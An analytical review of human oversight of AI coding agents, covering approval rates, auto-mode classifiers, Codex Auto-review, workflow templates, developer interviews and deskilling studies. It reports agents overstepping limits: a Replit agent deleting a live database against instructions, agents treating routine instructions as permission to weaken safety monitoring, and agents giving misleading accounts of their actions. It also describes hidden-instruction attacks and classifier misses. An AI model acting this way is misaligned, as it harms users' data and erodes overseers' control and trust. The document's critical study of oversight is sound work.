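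The settings people choose are stronger evidence that many don't want to judge individual commands. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because the agent can write the program itself. It isn't clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. Either way, at least about a quarter of users had given the agent nearly unrestricted use of the shell. The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

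At some point, 62% of users had turned the checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. The 97% approval rate therefore covers only the prompts people still see. Turning the checks off may sometimes be sensible, for instance on a machine that holds nothing valuable, but the records don't distinguish those sessions from ones where a bad command could reach a company's database.

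Rejecting 39% of plans doesn't show that people judge plans well. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, most participants trusted flawed plans, and editing made some good plans worse. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports an experiment where, in 86% of decisions, analysts using Claude Code chose the method the agent had been told to favor. Without influence, the expected figure would be about 50%. People also don't necessarily keep important decisions for themselves. More than half of about 250,000 Claude conversations involved delegating a consequential task, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026).

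### How classifier review became the default

Anthropic released Claude Code's auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* reported that the mode was available on Team plans if an administrator allowed it, and that manual approval remained the default.

In the March version that Anthropic describes, the classifier did not review reading files or editing them inside the project folder, since users can inspect and undo those edits. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder went to a fast filter that leaned towards blocking. If the filter flagged an action, the model checked it again, this time reasoning about it before deciding whether to block it.

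The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results. It also doesn't read the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. It treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the closest matching name. The classifier blocks the cancellation because the user may have meant another job. The same rule might stop a refund request for an order number the customer never gave, since the classifier couldn't tell which item the customer wanted to return. The block could lead the agent to ask.

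In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls and let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic called the switch to auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully before approving it.

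By August, the company was arguing that few people review that carefully, citing the approval rate and its experiment with 1,053 testers. On August 14, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) reported that it stayed optional for enterprise customers and on other companies' cloud platforms. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the same three plans. By December, auto mode was the default in the terminal and VS Code on every plan.

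The effect of auto mode depends on how a user worked before. Users who read every prompt no longer decide for themselves whether to approve each action, while those with a broad standing rule gain a check, because auto mode suspends rules that would let the agent run any program. But users who had set their own default keep it unless they agree to switch. These users could include many of the people who had turned the checks off, who have the most to gain from a classifier.

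The user still decides in some situations. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* also lists actions that no mode approves automatically:

- tools for which the user or their organization has set a rule to ask
- commands that would delete critical folders, although users who turn all checks off can disable some of these prompts too
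- questions that the agent puts to the user

The last item means that even in a session with the checks off, the user can choose between approaches if the model offers a choice. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve some actions, such as sending company secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

It is hard to judge from denials alone whether the classifier is blocking the right actions. At Gusto, a company that uses Claude Code, about 10% of one team's sessions included a denial. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But if the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of actions, a session with 26 reviewed actions has about a 10% chance of at least one wrong denial. The figure would be more informative if Gusto had reported how many denials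 its engineers agreed with.

OpenAI has made a similar change to Codex. Users used to choose between approving many actions and giving the agent full access. In April 2026, the company added Auto-review, in which a separate agent reviews any action that would leave the sandbox, a restricted area where commands can do only limited damage. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI:

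| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewing agent, which approved them | 713 |
| Denied, after which Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, after which Codex stopped and asked the user | 3 |

Under manual approval, the user would have faced 720 prompts instead of three. Those three are also more likely to deserve attention, which could help with the problem of rare errors. But the user no longer sees the 713 approved actions, and the table doesn't show how many were mistakes. Trębacz and colleagues say only that Auto-review still catches "many of the actions humans would want stopped".

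Anthropic commissioned a testing firm, Trajectory Labs, to compare the two products by hiding malicious instructions in material the agents read. None of the 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.8% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Without review, the rates were 0.09% for the Claude models and 19% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Claude models therefore resisted nearly all the attacks by themselves, which left the classifier almost nothing to catch. The test gives better evidence of the value of review for OpenAI's agent, where attacks succeeded less than a third as often with it. According to Anthropic, OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

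### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the harm done in real sessions under the two kinds of review. In May and June 2026, it took sessions flagged by its safety systems from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, and separately graded how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A score of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

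About 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained harm of at least that level that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Anthropic found that the share was higher with manual approval at every level of severity it tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems also flagged. Suppose 10,000 manual sessions and 10,000 auto mode sessions each include 10 with serious harm, and the systems flag all 20. If they also flag 149 harmless manual sessions and 407 harmless auto mode sessions, the shares are 10 of 159 (6.3%) and 10 of 417 (2.4%), although the amount of harm is the same. The systems might flag more harmless sessions in auto mode if those sessions run longer, for example. To rule out this kind of effect, Anthropic would have to report harm as a share of all sessions.

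Users also weren't randomly assigned to a mode. Those who adopted auto mode early may have given the agent different work or had better safeguards around it. Auto mode ran only on newer models at launch. If that still held in May, some of the gap could come from older models behaving worse in the manual sessions. And because of the standing rules, a session with manual approval may include many actions that nobody approved.

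The grading also makes the result less certain, because Anthropic doesn't report whether people checked the model's scores, and it is hard to tell from a transcript whether the user requested an action or merely went along with it. Anthropic also gives no sample sizes. With 1,000 flagged sessions in each group, a difference of 63 to 24 would be very unlikely to arise by chance, but with 100 in each, a difference of 6 to 2 could easily do so. The result agrees with the experiment on testers, which had a much stronger design, but by itself it is weak evidence that classifier review prevents harm.

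### Approval steps in published automations

Anthropic's and OpenAI's records mainly cover people working at a computer with a programming agent. Many other automations run in the background, and the person who builds one decides in advance whether anyone will approve its actions. In *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026) studied 6,003 public templates for n8n, a platform for connecting language models to email, databases and other services. They used software to trace each path from a language model to an action outside the workflow, such as sending a message, and to check whether the path included an approval step.

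| Path from the model's output to an outside action | Share of workflows |
|---|---|
| Passes through a human approval step | 2.8% |
| Passes through automatic checks or other logic | 41.8% |
| Goes straight to the action | 26.5% |
| No such path found | 22.7% |
| The software couldn't trace the model's output | 6.2% |

About 4% of workflows with a path to an outside action have an approval step. This figure can overstate human approval, because a workflow counted as human-approved if any of its paths had such a step, even when others had none. It also misses some human control, because the software detected only explicit approval steps. For example, one template drafts replies to incoming email and saves them for the user to send, so the user makes the decision even though the workflow has no approval step.

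Some templates use more careful designs than a yes-or-no prompt. In one, a language model edits a text and the workflow requests approval by Slack or email. If nobody answers in time, the request goes to a manager. In another, a model extracts invoice details, and a person chooses whether to approve each ambiguous invoice as paid, approve it as unpaid or archive it. The person is selecting from a short list, but the workflow's designer wrote the options in advance, so the model can't leave out the right one.

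These are templates, and many serve as examples or tutorials. A company that adopts one may add or remove an approval step before using it. The study by Tang and colleagues therefore shows what people publish as a starting point, which may matter because users often leave defaults unchanged.

Approval steps are more common in published instructions for programming agents. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) examined 50 reusable "loops" from a public catalogue. Each loop gives an agent a goal, a way to check its work and a rule for when to stop, so it can continue without a new prompt at every step. Human approval appears in 36% of the loops, mostly before actions that are destructive, involve money, affect a live system or reach outside the project.

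Only one of the 50 loops uses a person as the main check on the quality of the work. In 70%, the main check is a test or a fixed rule, and in 22% it is another model's judgment. So the designers of these loops mostly use people to authorize dangerous steps and software to judge quality. This division makes sense for code, which software can test, but it would be harder to apply to a hotel booking, where quality depends partly on the user's taste.

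Macedo classified the loops alone, from a single catalogue, so another reader might count some differently. The 36% can't be compared directly with the 2.8% for n8n, because Macedo read each loop's description while Tang and colleagues used software to find approval steps. People start 78% of the loops by hand, so even a loop without an approval step usually begins with someone deciding to run the agent.

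## Interviews, skill studies and incident reports

Usage records show how often people approve, interrupt or delegate, but rarely why. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom used agents daily, about how they oversee programming agents at work. The hour-long interviews took place in July and August 2025 and covered what developers do before, during and after an agent's run.

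### Four kinds of oversight work

| Oversight work | What the developers did | What made it hard |
|---|---|---|
| Setting limits beforehand | Wrote standing instructions; listed things the agent must never delete | They knew little about how the agent worked, and sometimes another team had set it up |
| Planning together | Drafted plans with the agent; split tasks into small parts; wrote key pieces of code themselves | They couldn't tell in advance how much detail the agent needed |
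| Watching | Glanced at the trace; noticed unusually long runs | The agent's stated reasons could be wrong, and corrections often failed |
| Reviewing afterwards | Read the changed code; ran tests | They hadn't written the code, and every fix called for another review |

The developers settled many of the main decisions during planning. One had learned not to leave an agent alone on a large project, because it would make an important technical choice in one part, forget it hours later and choose differently in another. A second developer told the agent which approach to take whenever there were several. Planning this way gives developers authority over the choices that shape later work, though the agent still picks each action.

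The developers rarely watched an agent work. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the developers gave agents small tasks, which finish quickly. One developer found that new instructions didn't correct an agent that had gone wrong, so he or she had to stop it and start again with a better prompt. Some of the interruptions in Anthropic's usage records may be restarts of this kind.

How carefully the developers reviewed finished work depended on its purpose. One read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, because colleagues would rely on knowing exactly how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Reviewing unfamiliar code was slow, and one developer spent quite a while working out how to change a font size.

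### Shortcuts in reviewing

To get through the reviewing, the developers used four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
- They took passed tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code or the agent's summary and expected any problem to stand out.
- They trusted the agent on unfamiliar material, such as a code library they had never used.

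Each of these can let errors through. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, about a third of attempts with a top-rated plan still ended in the wrong result. A test checks only what its writer thought of. If the kettle assistant wrote a test requiring the refund request to name the later order, its wrong request would pass. One developer argued that people could ignore the code if they took full responsibility for the tests, but then they would have to review the tests just as carefully.

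Trusting the agent on unfamiliar material is especially risky because the developer has little basis for judging the result. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier, after checking every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Another gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when they agreed, although two models can make the same mistake.

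Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can read. The researchers didn't check the code, so the interviews can't show how many mistakes the developers missed. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most had generous access to AI tools. The four kinds of work partly reflect the interview questions, which covered each stage of a run. The study is therefore good evidence that skilled users do these things, but not of how common they are.

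### The ironies of automation

Developers who hand over the writing of code also get less practice at it, which could make them worse at reviewing it. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the same problem in industrial plants, where operators watched automatic controls and took over when something went wrong. Designers often automated a plant because they considered people unreliable, yet left them the tasks that nobody knew how to automate. Those tasks included emergencies, for which the operators would be poorly prepared:

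- Manual skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only been watching may handle the controls like a beginner.
- People build up knowledge of a process by acting on it and seeing what happens, and they recall it more easily if they use it often.
- Someone who runs a plant by hand knows what state it is in. Manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for this, but an operator who has to take over suddenly must act without it.
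- Even highly motivated people can't keep watching something on which very little happens for more than about half an hour.

Bainbridge also saw a contradiction in asking people to check a computer that was installed because it made better decisions than they did. If their judgment wasn't good enough to make the decisions, it may not be good enough to tell which of the computer's decisions to accept.

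The first people to supervise automated plants could draw on skills from years of manual control, but later generations would lack those skills. The most successful automated systems might therefore need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

Not all of this applies to LLM agents. A programming agent can usually wait while a developer reads the code, whereas a pilot can't pause a flight to study the controls. But a developer who reviews an agent's code also starts without the understanding that comes from writing it, and people who use agents from the beginning of their careers may never learn to do the work alone.

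### The argument that oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to agents. Mitchell and Ghosh also worked on the 2025 paper that opposed fully autonomous agents. The new argument has five steps:

1. To oversee an agent, a person needs to know the task, understand what the agent is currently doing and be willing to question it.
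2. People maintain these abilities by doing the work and thinking it through themselves.
3. The agent takes over most of that work and leaves the person to approve steps and check results.
4. The person's abilities weaken, so they miss more mistakes.
5. If companies train the agent on users' approvals, careless approvals teach it to write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which people then check even less.

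Mitchell and colleagues summarize this as "oversight degrades the overseer". They present the fifth step as a possible feedback loop and report no new data.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorize. This difference explains why overseeing an agent is harder, but people could still get better at it with practice. One interviewed developer described having a sense of what the agent usually gets right and wrong. A person might therefore lose skill at the task while gaining skill at supervising the agent, and their argument doesn't establish which effect is larger.

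Researchers could measure what share of an agent's mistakes people catch before and after several months of overseeing it. The available studies test only whether people who have worked with AI do worse without it.

### Doctors before and after AI

Some of the most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen while the doctor looks.

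Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 (summarized in Zhou 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the change with 648 from the three months after it, all done without AI. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

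The study measured a drop in the doctors' performance without AI, but AI may not have caused it. The doctors examined different patients in the two periods, and adjusting for characteristics such as age and sex may not have removed every relevant difference. Zhou also notes that the study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which could affect how much they found. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, hardly changed.

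*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no clear loss of skill among doctors in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed a total of 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found a growth at least 5 mm across.

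| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before.

Both results could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when the researchers measured their work without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may therefore be temporary.

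The Norwegian trial could also have missed a loss of skill. The experienced doctors found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The margin of error for this group is still wide enough to include a drop of about five percentage points. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, and their first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average, so normal improvement could have hidden a decline. Three of the seven performed no more than 25 examinations in the last phase.

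*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews research on AI and doctors' diagnostic performance. Of its nine main studies, only the Polish one measured doctors' unaided skill after they had used AI. Sánchez concludes that evidence of this kind doesn't establish how large or lasting the effects are.

### People who learn with AI

Most experiments on AI and skill involve people who are still learning, so they measure whether a skill develops rather than whether an existing skill fades. Their findings still matter for oversight, because people may end up reviewing work they never learned to do.

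In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) reviews experiments by Bastani and colleagues, Shen and Tamkin, Liu and colleagues, and Contractor and Reyes, among others. The paper's table compares people who had AI with those who didn't.

| Experiment | While using AI | Afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues: about 1,000 high-school students, with an ordinary AI tutor | Practice scores 48% higher | Exam scores 17% lower |
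| The same experiment, with a tutor that gave hints instead of solutions | Practice scores 127% higher | No detectable loss |
| Shen and Tamkin: professional software engineers learning a new code library | No significant time saving | Quiz scores 17% lower |
| Liu and colleagues: 1,222 people in several trials | Better performance | Scores about 0.42 standard deviations lower |
| Contractor and Reyes: 211 people | – | Test scores 0.27 standard deviations higher |

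How people used AI seems to explain some of these differences. In the trials by Liu and colleagues, the harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions. Contractor and Reyes found that people who asked for explanations gained most. But participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been better learners anyway. Bastani and colleagues assigned students to a type of tutor, which makes their comparison stronger.

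People may also remember less of their work when they produce it with AI. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with AI averaged 0.89 on a coding assessment, while those without it averaged 0.69. But immediately afterwards, only 14 of the 29 students with AI could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 22 of the 26 without. This fits an interview in which a developer reported only a surface-level understanding of code the agent had written.

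Two other studies are harder to interpret because people chose whether to use AI. In the logic-puzzle experiment of *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, against 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. Those who asked may have been weaker to begin with. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests. Signs of relying on AI were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those linked to the rosters of two elite competitions.

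### Reports of less effort

Surveys can show that people feel they are thinking less, but not that they have become less able to think. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Respondents described 936 tasks and reported thinking critically in 59% of them. They generally felt that critical thinking took less effort with AI. They were less likely to report thinking critically when they had more confidence in the AI, and more likely when they had more confidence in themselves.

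These tools are partly meant to save effort, and someone who thinks less about a routine email hasn't necessarily lost any skill. Participants also answered the survey only once, so it can't show a decline. Lee and colleagues found that some of the effort had moved from doing the work to checking the AI's output, which might even give people more practice at oversight.

Among the software practitioners surveyed for *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64.2% named skill degradation as a problem, and the same percentage reported significant learning benefits from AI. According to the paper, these answers don't establish a measurable change in ability.

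### Remedies and the evidence for them

Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for the companies that build agents and the organizations that use them. They cite earlier research on many of these remedies, but report no trials showing that the remedies preserve people's ability to oversee agents.

Organizations could rotate people between work with and without AI, or have them regularly do the underlying task unaided. Bainbridge similarly suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practice on a simulator if that wasn't possible. The Polish study gives some reason for doubt, because its doctors continued to perform some examinations without AI and still found fewer adenomas in them. If AI did cause the drop, mixing the two kinds of work wasn't enough to prevent it.

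Breaks and shorter shifts are meant to reduce tiredness, not restore lost skill. They fit the evidence on mind wandering and falling catch rates during long sessions, but a rested reviewer may still not understand the code.

Training could teach people which mistakes to expect from an agent and how to notice when their attention is slipping. This may reduce over-reliance, but it doesn't always prevent it. Sánchez cites a trial in which doctors trained to use AI were still misled by its wrong advice.

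Organizations could also plant errors, like the fake requests described earlier. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses an error could take a break, change tasks or be retrained. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. An organization could reduce that risk by telling reviewers in advance that some errors are planted.

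Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether reviewers spend less time on each decision while approving just as much. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that people may adapt to the measure without reviewing any better. A reviewer could leave each request open for longer.

Under other proposals, reviewers would know the task, get credit for careful work and not benefit from approving the agent's output. A bank could arrange this for staff who review loan decisions, but a developer who uses an agent to meet a deadline benefits from approving its work.

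One proposal for the software, close to selection, is for the agent to show several options instead of one recommendation before an action with serious consequences. Comparing options might give people more practice at judging than approving a single recommendation does, but none of the skill studies here tested this.

### Two incidents

Besides loss of skill, oversight can fail when an agent goes beyond what a person has authorized. In July 2025, an agent from Replit, whose software builds apps from users' descriptions, deleted a live production database. Jason Lemkin, the investor who was using the agent, said it had instructions not to change anything without permission. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite the case as an example of the damage agents can do.

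According to that account, nobody approved a bad proposal, so this wasn't over-reliance. Lemkin had made the right decision, but the agent could still act against it. As with any written constraint, only the harness could have enforced the instruction, by blocking deletions or denying the agent access to the live database. An approval prompt might also have stopped the command if the user had read it carefully.

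In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. Such instructions do authorize some action, so the difficulty is deciding how far the permission extends. Claude Code's classifier has sometimes made the same kind of mistake, as in the "clean up the PR" case.

A single incident can prove that a failure is possible and reveal a missing safeguard, but it can't show how common the failure is. Ten reported deletions could mean one in a thousand runs or one in ten million, depending on how often people use such agents. Incident reports also leave out most of the cases in which a person refused a bad action in time, so researchers can't use them to calculate how often people catch bad actions. The agent's own explanation may not settle what went wrong, because agents can give misleading accounts of their behavior, as Mitchell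 and colleagues point out. To find out whether another design would have prevented the damage, researchers would need to recreate the situation many times with that design and compare the results.
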